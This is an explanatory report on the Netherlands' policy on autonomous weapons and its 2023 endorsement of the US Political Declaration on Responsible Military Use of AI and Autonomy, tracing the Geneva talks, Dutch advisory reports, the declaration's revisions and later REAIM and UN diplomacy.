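# The Netherlands and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

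## What the Netherlands had decided about autonomous weapons by 2022

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding, US-led statement on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The Netherlands endorsed it in 2023. In June 2022, the Dutch government had told its parliament that it wanted an explicit international ban on some autonomous weapons, which a non-binding statement cannot impose. Its endorsement could therefore mean that it had changed its policy or that it was pursuing two policies at once.

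### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. Automating other functions, such as in-flight refuelling, does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, gives the Israeli Harpy as an example. The Harpy searches an area chosen by its operators and attacks enemy radar installations that match preprogrammed criteria. The operators do not know which radar it will attack, and they cannot stop it after activation. The Goalkeeper, an anti-aircraft gun on Dutch frigates, also selects its own targets, but a human supervisor can shut it down, though perhaps not before a first mistaken shot.

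International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not explicitly ban such weapons, but three of its general rules make them hard to use lawfully. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, not civilians. A man firing a gun into the air may be a fighter or a wedding guest, and in 2015 the AIV and CAVV did not foresee any weapon that could tell which. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A sensor might count the people near a tank, but whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to them depends on what the tank is about to do and how much that matters to the battle. Precautions in attack require attackers to keep checking the target and to call off the attack if the facts change, but nobody can call the Harpy back after launch, even if a bus full of refugees stops beside the radar.

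This does not make every such weapon unlawful. On the high seas, under water or in thinly populated areas, a commander can often be fairly sure in advance that no civilians are near, and can do the legal assessment before launch. Whether an attack is lawful then depends mostly on where and when the commander uses the weapon, and much less on how the weapon works. This later made it difficult for Dutch advisers to say which weapons to ban.

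### The forum in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW (Reaching Critical Will, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*). It had 128 parties in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The convention itself contains only general provisions. Its five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties can add more protocols (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*), and a sixth is the obvious place for rules on autonomous weapons.

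The parties began discussing the subject in 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that meets several times a year. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence, considered the group's most tangible result so far to be a set of 11 guiding principles from 2019. These affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

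The parties decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document of the November 2026 review conference. The parties settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open. The consensus rule also keeps major military powers in the talks, because the other parties cannot outvote them.

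### The advice of 2015

Two standing bodies shaped the Dutch position. The independent Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises government and parliament on foreign policy, on request or on its own initiative. The Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV) does the same for international law, according to Platform Rijksoverheid Online's *Advisory Committee on Public International Law*. They worked on autonomous weapons through two joint committees, and a retired lieutenant-general chaired each.

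The 2015 report by the AIV and CAVV centred on meaningful human control, by which they meant that people consciously choose to use a weapon, with adequate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. People could exercise this control through the whole targeting process, from setting objectives and choosing a weapon to planning the mission, without having to approve each shot. A Harpy could therefore be under meaningful human control even though nobody can stop it in flight. The committees held the commander who decides to deploy the weapon responsible, so they rejected the argument, common among campaigners, that autonomous weapons leave nobody to hold accountable.

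The committees also advised against a ban or a moratorium. Much of the technology was civilian, so it would be hard to separate permitted from forbidden development, and harder still to enforce the distinction. States had not agreed on a definition of what they would be suspending. Only five participants (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) had supported the idea at the CCW meeting of April 2015. The committees saw no need for new law. They proposed an interpretative guide to the existing rules, strict legal review of new weapons, and revisiting the subject after five years.

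The peace organisation PAX objected that this missed the moral point. It argued that decisions over life and death should not be left to a machine, even if such weapons could one day obey the law of war. The government stayed close to its advisers' views in the response that ministers Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) sent to parliament on 4 March 2016. The government held that the legal debate belonged first of all in the CCW, to which every NATO member is a party. It listed twelve countries, including Mexico, Egypt and Pakistan, that wanted additional restrictions, as most campaign groups did.

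### The advice of 2021

Parliament was less patient. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a motion by Sven Koopmans, a member for the liberal VVD, asking for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction, among which he included autonomous weapons. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj, of the social-liberal D66, proposed a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The government, citing fast progress in robotics and AI, had asked the advisers on 30 June 2020 for the update they had suggested (AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020)). The summary of the new report, AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), is dated 3 December 2021, ten days before a CCW review conference opened in Geneva.

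In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the AIV and CAVV reversed their main conclusion and called on the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without human control, and binding rules for semi-autonomous ones, which retain some human control. They wrote that the law had not changed since 2015, but that the weapons were developing faster. The United States, China and Russia were spending heavily, armed groups were acquiring drones, and Azerbaijan had used Israeli munitions that find and attack targets on their own, including the Harpy, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The committees still considered a moratorium unworkable, for much the same reasons as before.

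The report was subtitled *The importance of regulation and investment*, and the committees wanted both. Because a human is too slow to stop a hypersonic missile, they wanted the Dutch armed forces to buy and help develop semi-autonomous weapons, under rules that secure meaningful human control from design and procurement through to use. They wanted the ban and the rules set out in a new protocol to the CCW or the Geneva Conventions, because the 11 guiding principles were too broad for the purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people, but the AIV and CAVV would allow semi-autonomous weapons to attack combatants where the risk to civilians is minimal.

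The case for the ban has a weakness. The committees argued that fully autonomous weapons are already unlawful by implication, because such weapons cannot themselves apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. But the Harpy cannot apply them either, and in 2015 the same two bodies had held that this makes no legal difference, since the duty to comply rests on whoever deploys the weapon. The committees also defined fully autonomous weapons in two ways. In one passage, a fully autonomous weapon is self-learning, while a semi-autonomous one cannot change its programmed criteria. On a five-level scale borrowed from academic work, the top, forbidden level is any weapon that selects and attacks targets based on goals set at activation, without further human involvement. The Harpy seems to fit the second definition but not the first, so anyone drafting a ban from the text would have had to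 choose between them. The committees listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous, and so as a weapon to regulate.

### The government's answer

Hoekstra and Ollongren replied to each of the ten recommendations in a letter to the House of Representatives on 17 June 2022. They called the letter the new basis of Dutch policy.

| Recommendation of the AIV and CAVV | Answer of the government |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to developments in autonomous weapons | Yes |
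| 2. Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Yes, "in full", with conditions on the definition |
| 3. Take a more active part in making rules for semi-autonomous weapons | Yes |
| 4. Urge states to put weapon reviews into national law, and seek publication of the results | In part: no compulsory full disclosure, and states choose their own legal form |
| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for those rules | Yes, but without a fixed definition |
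| 6. Develop such weapons with allies; control exports and screen investments | Largely |
| 7. Press NATO allies for common standards and interoperable systems | Yes, more strongly than before |
| 8. Make explainable AI the basis of Dutch policy on semi-autonomous weapons | Yes |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and scientific institutions | Yes |
| 10. Have the report updated in good time | Yes, at an unspecified later date |

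The answers to the second and fifth recommendations changed the policy more than the table suggests. The ministers accepted the ban but applied it to weapons that cannot be developed and used in accordance with existing international law. This makes it less important whether a weapon counts as "fully" autonomous, and it mostly resolves the problem with the Harpy. However, the ban's scope now depends on a legal judgement about each weapon, which states may make differently. Hoekstra and Ollongren worried that too broad a definition might include the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence missile, which they considered vital to national security, and that too narrow a one would ban nothing that anybody uses. They also wanted every state that is developing autonomous weapons to join the ban, and they reserved the right to study even unlawful weapons that an enemy might field.

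The ministers wanted to regulate everything outside the ban by requiring human control. They thought the advisers' criteria were a good start: the type of target, how long the weapon operates and over what area, the circumstances, and how well people and machines work together. They declined to define meaningful human control because how much is enough would depend on the situation. A missile coming in over open sea, for example, calls for different limits than a chaotic fight in a crowded city. They said the purpose of control was to preserve human judgement. The Dutch original of their letter, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), puts this more strongly than the English translation, stating that meaningful human control is "in fact" about the human capacity to judge. In 2015 the advisers had expressly preferred "control" to "judgement" as the key term.

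The letter sorts the states in the GGE into four rough camps. The first thinks existing law is enough. The second wants to clarify existing law but will not commit to a ban or new obligations. The ministers acknowledged that the Netherlands had long belonged to this camp. The third wants to ban some weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and place obligations on the rest. The fourth would ban many autonomous weapons and place far-reaching obligations on the rest. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not explicitly say that the Netherlands had moved, but the policy they described is that of the third camp.

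They also wrote that a political declaration or code of conduct had been suggested several times instead of a new protocol, an idea that mattered a good deal eight months later. They neither backed the idea nor argued against it, and said only that the direction of the process was still unclear. Their preference for a protocol shows elsewhere in the letter, where they twice gave a new CCW protocol as an example of how to secure the ban and never gave a declaration as one. But it was only an example, and they did not rule out other forms.

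The ministers were much more definite about leaving the CCW. Some states and campaign groups wanted to move the subject to another forum, where a willing majority could write a treaty without the objectors, as had happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ministers answered that many CCW members, including major military powers, had little interest in such a process, and that it was highly doubtful whether a treaty could be effective without them. The argument is reasonable, but it left the Dutch ban dependent on the states least inclined to accept it. In the same letter, the government announced an international conference on the military use of AI in general, with autonomous weapons as only one subject. This became the summit in The Hague at which the United States launched its declaration.

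### Two tiers

By the summer of 2022, the Netherlands had in substance adopted the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law and regulates all others. The Dutch worked out more detailed categories in 2024, the year they began chairing the GGE.

The first tier needs to be binding law. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, but each state decides for itself whether its own weapon can comply. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons, but not to show anyone the result. A treaty could set one standard for all its parties and give them grounds to call a weapon that fails it a breach. A political declaration leaves every state free to interpret the standard in its own favour, or to drop the commitment when a rival fields something new.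 A treaty would not bind states that stay out, which is why the ministers cared so much about who joined.

The second tier is less demanding. The government wanted firmer rules there too, but much of the work is testing, training, legal review and setting clear lines of responsibility, which states can begin without a treaty. In 2021 the AIV and CAVV suggested exchanging best practices, drawing up codes of conduct and writing an interpretative guide alongside any protocol. A non-binding declaration could cover some of this.

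## The declaration's launch, revision and Dutch endorsement in 2023

The summit in The Hague grew out of the Koopmans motion of April 2019, which called for a treaty or other binding rules. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) was about new weapons that are cheaper and easier to make, could kill on an unprecedented scale, and fall outside existing non-proliferation treaties. It did not name AI or any other technology.

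The government did not want such a treaty. Foreign minister Stef Blok answered in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019) that existing international law was sufficient for the time being and that the new technologies were too diverse for one agreement. Two years later Ben Knapen, then foreign minister, proposed a conference to carry out the motion. He explained in the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) that it would focus on AI and that he wanted a concrete step towards international norms based on existing law. By January 2023, three weeks before the summit, the ministers wanted an international closing statement, according to the Dutch government's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023).

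The motion had requested binding rules, but it led to a conference with a non-binding result. The ministers still told parliament afterwards that they had carried out the motion, which is a generous interpretation. *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues in part that binding agreements on military AI only make sense if enough countries support them.

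### The summit's two documents

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, including 80 national delegations. Two documents came out of the summit, and people often confuse them.

The hosts drafted their own document, the Call to Action, after consulting countries from every region. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, reports that 57 governments backed it. They included the United States and China, but not Brazil, India, Israel or South Africa. Russia was not invited. The signatories promised to continue the dialogue and invited states to write national strategies for military AI. They also invited companies, academics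 and civil society to join the discussion (REAIM, 2023). The document contains little that a defence ministry could apply to a particular system. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, found no substantial new measures or guidelines in it.

Bonnie Jenkins, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security, launched the American declaration at the end of the summit, The Independent reported. She invited all states to join (Malay Mail, 2023) and described the American approach as one of "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should exploit AI while using it safely and lawfully. China preferred to work through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and did not endorse the declaration that year.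 The Netherlands supported the Call to Action in February but did not endorse the declaration until November.

The Dutch reacted warmly on the day. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) promised "full support and commitment" to the American initiative and to South Korea's plan to host the next summit. He also said the summit's work differed from traditional arms control and was much more about managing risk. But earlier that day, in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) had compared the moment to 1995, when states banned blinding lasers before anyone deployed them. That ban is a binding protocol to the CCW, and the Dutch wanted the same kind of rule for some autonomous weapons.

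Campaigners criticized the declaration from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called it an attempt to undermine the effort to get one. That suspicion had some basis, since the United States opposed a binding instrument in the GGE. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), welcomed the initiative as a positive signal but judged it too weak for the risks of autonomous weapons.

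### From twelve practices to ten measures

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve practices of the February 2023 text. The practices added little to the principles that the US Defense Department had adopted in 2020 and that NATO had largely matched in 2021, so the Netherlands, as a NATO member, had already accepted much of the substance. Even so, the article, published on 30 October 2023, lists no endorsing states.

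The United States then revised the text with other governments. Ten measures remain in the November version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The negotiators dropped the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to a separate list of commitments, removing only its reference to exports. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrongly wrote that they had abandoned the promise of continued discussions altogether.

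The main differences are these (the letters are those of the November measures):

| Subject | February 2023 text | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Adopt and implement "these principles" (A) |
| Law | Take "effective steps" to ensure only lawful use | Take "appropriate steps" to ensure lawful use; also consider using AI to protect civilians (B) |
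| Senior officials | Oversee "all" high-consequence applications | Oversee them "effectively and appropriately" (C) |
| Care by personnel | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care (E) |
| Development records | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defence personnel (F) |
| Training | Understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, and reduce automation bias (G) |
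| Shutting systems down | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | This ability is one example of an appropriate safeguard (J) |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of critical actions | No provision |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No provision |

The measures on bias (D), defined uses (H) and testing (I) hardly changed.

The nuclear passage had asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made this pledge in 2022. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) mentions the working paper they submitted that year to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Depp attributes the deletion to many signatories' reluctance to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. He does not name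 these states, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands was one of them. The deletion had little immediate effect, because the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the declaration in November 2023 were the three that had already made the pledge. But it removed a text that other nuclear powers might have joined later. Depp and Kahn both wanted the United States to pursue the idea elsewhere.

Depp considered the other changes improvements or "exceedingly minor". Some were improvements, such as the new sentence on protecting civilians. The deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to dismiss as minor, at least from a Dutch point of view, because Hoekstra and Ollongren had written in 2022 that preserving human judgement was the whole purpose of human control. The introduction still calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", and measure G covers training people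 to make good judgements, but the measures no longer include a direct instruction to states to keep human judgement in the use of AI weapons.

### What the ten measures ask for

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army, commented on the November text in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They set out to promote the declaration, and their reading does not bind other endorsing states. It is still useful because the force of the measures depends heavily on a few qualifying words.

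"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures, partly because the measures cover such a wide range of systems. "Military AI capabilities" include weapons and decision support, but also payroll, accounting and recruitment software, which does not need to be tested as strictly as a missile. Steene and Jenks therefore read the word as calling for stricter testing and stronger safeguards when the possible consequences are worse. This makes sense, but each state assesses its own systems and no outside body checks the result.

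Under Measure B, states should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI in line with their respective legal obligations. Legal reviews are only one example, and Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of armed conflict and procedures for reporting violations. The word "respective" matters because states have joined different treaties and the declaration adds nothing to their existing obligations. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires the Netherlands to review new weapons, so for the Dutch the measure adds most where AI is not part of a weapon. The measure's second sentence, on using AI to apply the law better and protect civilians, goes beyond what the law requires, but states need only "consider" such uses.

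Three measures concern oversight. Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice. Steene and Jenks stress that this requires work inside defence organisations as well as a political signature. Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", a term the declaration does not define. The American model for this is a directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Measure C does not cover the use of fielded systems, which Steene and Jenks place under measures B, E and G.

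The third is Measure F, which says that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system should be transparent to and auditable by a state's "relevant defense personnel". Depp welcomed the word "transparent" as a stronger commitment than the February text, which called only for auditability. The same edit also specified who should have this access. Steene and Jenks say that the measure does not require access for anyone outside the defence establishment, so it gives a parliament or an ally no right to inspect these materials.

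The two measures on people are E and G. Under E, "relevant personnel" should exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using military AI. The word "relevant" is there because the engineers who build a system are rarely the soldiers who operate it, and each group is responsible for its own part. For Steene and Jenks, appropriate care in war includes obeying the law of armed conflict. Under G, both those who use a system and those who approve its use should be trained to understand its limits and judge whether it suits the situation. The training should also counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations without scrutiny. G is probably the most practical of the ten measures, because an officer who approves targets suggested by software can satisfy every formal rule about human involvement and still add nothing to the decision.

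The remaining measures mostly concern engineering. Under Measure D, states should minimise "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks defend the qualifier with the example of software that screens soldiers for promotion, which an army may deliberately design to favour air defence specialists or people with language skills. Unintended bias would include favouring soldiers by race, religion or sex, and they consider it impossible to eliminate completely. Under Measure H, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses, and under Measure I they should undergo "appropriate and rigorous" testing within those uses throughout their lives. Measure I depends on Measure H, because nobody can test a system properly without knowing what it is for. A system that keeps learning after deployment may change after passing its tests, so states should also check, for instance by monitoring it, that its critical safety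 features still work.

Measure J calls for appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to shut down a system that misbehaves. "Unintended" is broader than "unlawful", since a lawful action can also have unwanted results. The safeguard can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human could. The rewording since February matters for a weapon like the Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch. Assuming the Harpy counts as military AI, the February text would have called for its makers to build in a way to disengage it. Under the November text, a state could argue that a limited search area or a short flight time is a sufficient safeguard.

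### The six commitments

The ten measures describe what states "should" do. A shorter list at the end sets out what the endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment to the declaration public and "release appropriate information" about how they implement it;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
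- continue discussions with the other endorsing states;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums, "without prejudice" to related discussions there.

None of this is legally binding, despite the firmer verb. The second commitment is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a state has published anything about implementation. It partly replaces the February practice of publishing principles, which measure A no longer includes. But the declaration sets no deadline or format for the information and names nobody to receive it, and the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much to release. The last commitment leaves states that also want a treaty free to keep seeking one in Geneva.

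### When the Netherlands endorsed

US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 countries besides the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the summit, are not among them.

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names 45 states besides the United States, including the Netherlands. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, dates the statement to 13 November, and Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post, also named the Netherlands among the countries that joined that Monday. The Dutch endorsement therefore became public between 1 and 13 November 2023, but the exact day the government gave it is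 unclear.

Fourteen states endorsed the declaration in those two weeks, including Austria, Greece, Türkiye and both summit hosts. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed that the CCW start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Austria's endorsement suggests that it, like the Netherlands, saw no conflict between the declaration and a treaty.

The Dutch government seems to have published no explanation at the time. It did not need parliament's approval, because the declaration is not a treaty. Hoekstra and Ollongren had already left the declaration out of a long letter to parliament on the results of the summit, sent on 23 June 2023, although Jenkins had launched it at their own summit and Hoekstra had promised to support it. The letter described the Call to Action, the planned summit in South Korea, and a new Global Commission of prominent figures who would advise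 on rules for military AI, and it repeated the two-tier policy on autonomous weapons. Their officials' April note on the summit's main results also omits the declaration.

The letter may simply have left out the declaration because it covered what the summit as a whole had achieved, and in June the declaration was still an American text with no public endorsers. That does not explain the government's silence after November. The government did confirm the endorsement in one sentence of its *National contribution to SG report* (2025), submitted to the United Nations in April, but gave no reasons.

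The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) gave parliament slightly more information in December 2025. Under "other initiatives", the ministers wrote that the defence ministry had joined the declaration and an American defence partnership. They valued both for exchanging knowledge, exploring cooperation and strengthening transatlantic ties, but did not discuss any of the declaration's ten measures.

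## Meetings of the endorsing states and the change in US policy, 2024 to 2026

The endorsing states had promised to put the ten measures into practice and to continue their discussions. The United States first brought them together in March 2024. By July 2026 it had suspended its efforts on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The Netherlands took part in the American process, but it did most of its diplomacy on military AI through the REAIM summits and the United Nations. At the UN it met American opposition.

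### The plenary in Maryland

The first plenary took place on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, just outside Washington. The US State and Defense Departments organised it, with the university's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) as co-host. According to CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, 161 people from 60 countries took part, some of them online. By the end, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, including one that did so during the meeting. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 of these states sent representatives and 14 other countries attended as observers.

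The meeting was deliberately closed to the public. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, wanted governments to discuss their practical difficulties with one another, whereas REAIM also includes campaigners and other outside groups. Closing the meeting may have made the discussion franker, but it left outsiders with little information about it.

A State Department official had set out the longer-term plan in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*. Endorsing states around the world would host annual plenaries, each of which would set the agenda for the coming year. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames and report back. The official thought even choosing delegates had helped, because governments had to work out which of their agencies should attend.

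Much of the programme drew on American practice. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of online guidance and tools released in November 2023. Delegates repeatedly discussed unintended bias, because skewed data could lead a military system to misidentify civilians as fighters.

The endorsing states also formed three working groups, which between them covered nine of the ten measures:

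| Working group | Led by | Subjects, with the letters of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards against failure (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care (E), auditable documentation (F), training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews (B), oversight by senior officials (C), unintended bias (D) |

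No particular group was responsible for Measure A, on getting armed forces to adopt and implement the principles, presumably because it covers all the other measures. A Pentagon official explained that the United States took the most technical subjects because it thought it had the most to add there.

The groups were loosely tasked with technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. The five leading states were also to collect other governments' views for a second plenary in 2025, whose location they had yet to choose.

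The declaration continued to attract support that year, though more slowly. On 29 October 2024 its supporters held a side event at the United Nations. According to UN Web TV's notice, the event would show how endorsing states were "putting principles into action" through expert exchanges and help for less experienced states. The same day, US deputy defense secretary Kathleen Hicks told a Pentagon forum that almost 60 nations had endorsed the declaration. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) named Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand among the newer endorsers. Palayer and Bruun put the year-end total at 58, a handful more than in March.

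It is unclear whether the second plenary took place. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), the next yearbook's chapter, describes the UN and REAIM activities of 2025 in detail. Its account of military AI that year mentions the declaration only as one of several initiatives in a UN report. This is weak evidence that the plenary did not take place, since a closed meeting is easy to miss.

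### What the Netherlands did

The Netherlands gave one of the national briefings in Maryland, as did South Korea and Ukraine. CISSM records only the topic, how governments were developing policies and practices to implement the declaration. The Netherlands did not lead a working group, and it is unclear whether it joined one because CISSM and Breaking Defense named only the leaders.

In December 2024 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion by Olger van Dijk of the NSC party. It asked the government to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI and, if possible, to achieve international norms. In its reply of 15 December 2025, the government gave separate sections to the REAIM summits, the Global Commission, the UN resolutions and the GGE. The declaration came last, under "other initiatives". The ministers did not present it as a list of norms that the Netherlands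 had already accepted, although it is one.

The Dutch defence ministry has done work that bears on the ten measures. It has a data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, which the ministers cited when writing about investing in AI and in the conditions for using it. Because the strategy dates from the same year as the endorsement, it is weak evidence that the endorsement changed anything. Researchers at the Dutch military academy are also working on how international law applies to military AI, and the ministry is studying how to apply the Global Commission's advice to armed forces.

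A blueprint from March 2025 is closer to the measures in the declaration. The Netherlands presented it at a conference of RAISE, a dialogue platform set up by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The blueprint is meant to help defence organisations implement a responsible AI policy, which is roughly the purpose of measure A. The ministers did not connect it to the declaration or explain in their letter how far the Dutch armed forces have followed it.

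Defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and two state secretaries gave more detail on 19 May 2026 in answers to two D66 members of parliament, recorded in the House of Representatives' *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026). The ministry was working on a process for acquiring AI responsibly and investigating how to verify and validate military AI so that the forces could use it safely. It would also check the output of AI models before using the models in operations, for example by running them in a simulation.

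Measure I calls for this kind of testing, but two and a half years after the endorsement, the ministry was still working out how to do it. This suggests that the Netherlands had not yet fully implemented the measure, though it does not mean that Dutch forces were using untested systems.

The ministers did not cite the declaration in any of their answers, even when the two members asked them whether they agreed that the Netherlands should set standards for military AI itself instead of leaving them to outside powers. In reply to that question, they cited international law, NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, REAIM and the GGE.

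Because NATO's principles overlap so much with the declaration, the Netherlands could be implementing most of the measures by following those principles. These documents are harder to reconcile with the commitment to release information. The government has told parliament about strategies, research and testing, but neither the letter nor the answers link any of it to particular measures. Neither shows whether senior Dutch officials oversee high-consequence AI, as they should under measure C. The Maryland briefing dealt directly with implementation, but the government gave it in private.

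### The UN resolutions

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea brought the first resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it in December by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against and five states abstaining. Russia complained, among other things, that the text would fragment existing talks and reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states.

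In his June 2025 report, the secretary-general recommended steps towards a dedicated UN process on military AI. The report listed the declaration among the initiatives that states had started themselves, but also recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive ones.

The second Dutch and South Korean resolution was more modest than this recommendation. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, companies, academics and civil society. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the Kingdom of the Netherlands said the exchanges would provide a "shared baseline" for later work. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, again with five abstentions.

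This time the United States voted against the resolution, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It had supported the first resolution, as Klare (2025) noted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At least two of the five opponents, the United States and Israel, had endorsed the declaration.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with central control over AI and American forces. The United States also said that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national ..." and would stifle innovation. The resolution did not create such a regime, and three days of discussion could not bind anyone. But the secretary-general had already recommended a dedicated process, so the Americans had some reason to expect further steps.

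The Dutch ministers sent their letter to parliament two weeks after the Assembly's vote. They reported that a large majority had adopted the resolution but did not mention that the United States had opposed it. The ministers valued the US declaration for strengthening transatlantic ties.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

The United States still supported the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. South Korea hosted it with the Netherlands, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its closing document, the Blueprint for Action, contains 20 non-binding actions. Palayer and Bruun count 63 states that adopted it, while the Dutch ministers' letter gives 61. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not adopt the document.

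The Blueprint is close to the declaration in substance. It calls for appropriate human involvement, and for people to be able to understand, explain and trace what a military AI system produces. It also draws attention to AI outside weapons, such as software that helps commanders make decisions.

The organisers postponed the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, from September 2025 to February 2026. The Netherlands helped prepare it in what the ministers called a "troika" with Spain and South Korea, and offered to help produce a broadly supported closing statement. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, Pathways to Action, and that the United States and China were not among them.

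Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, thought governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but feared accepting them if its adversaries did not.

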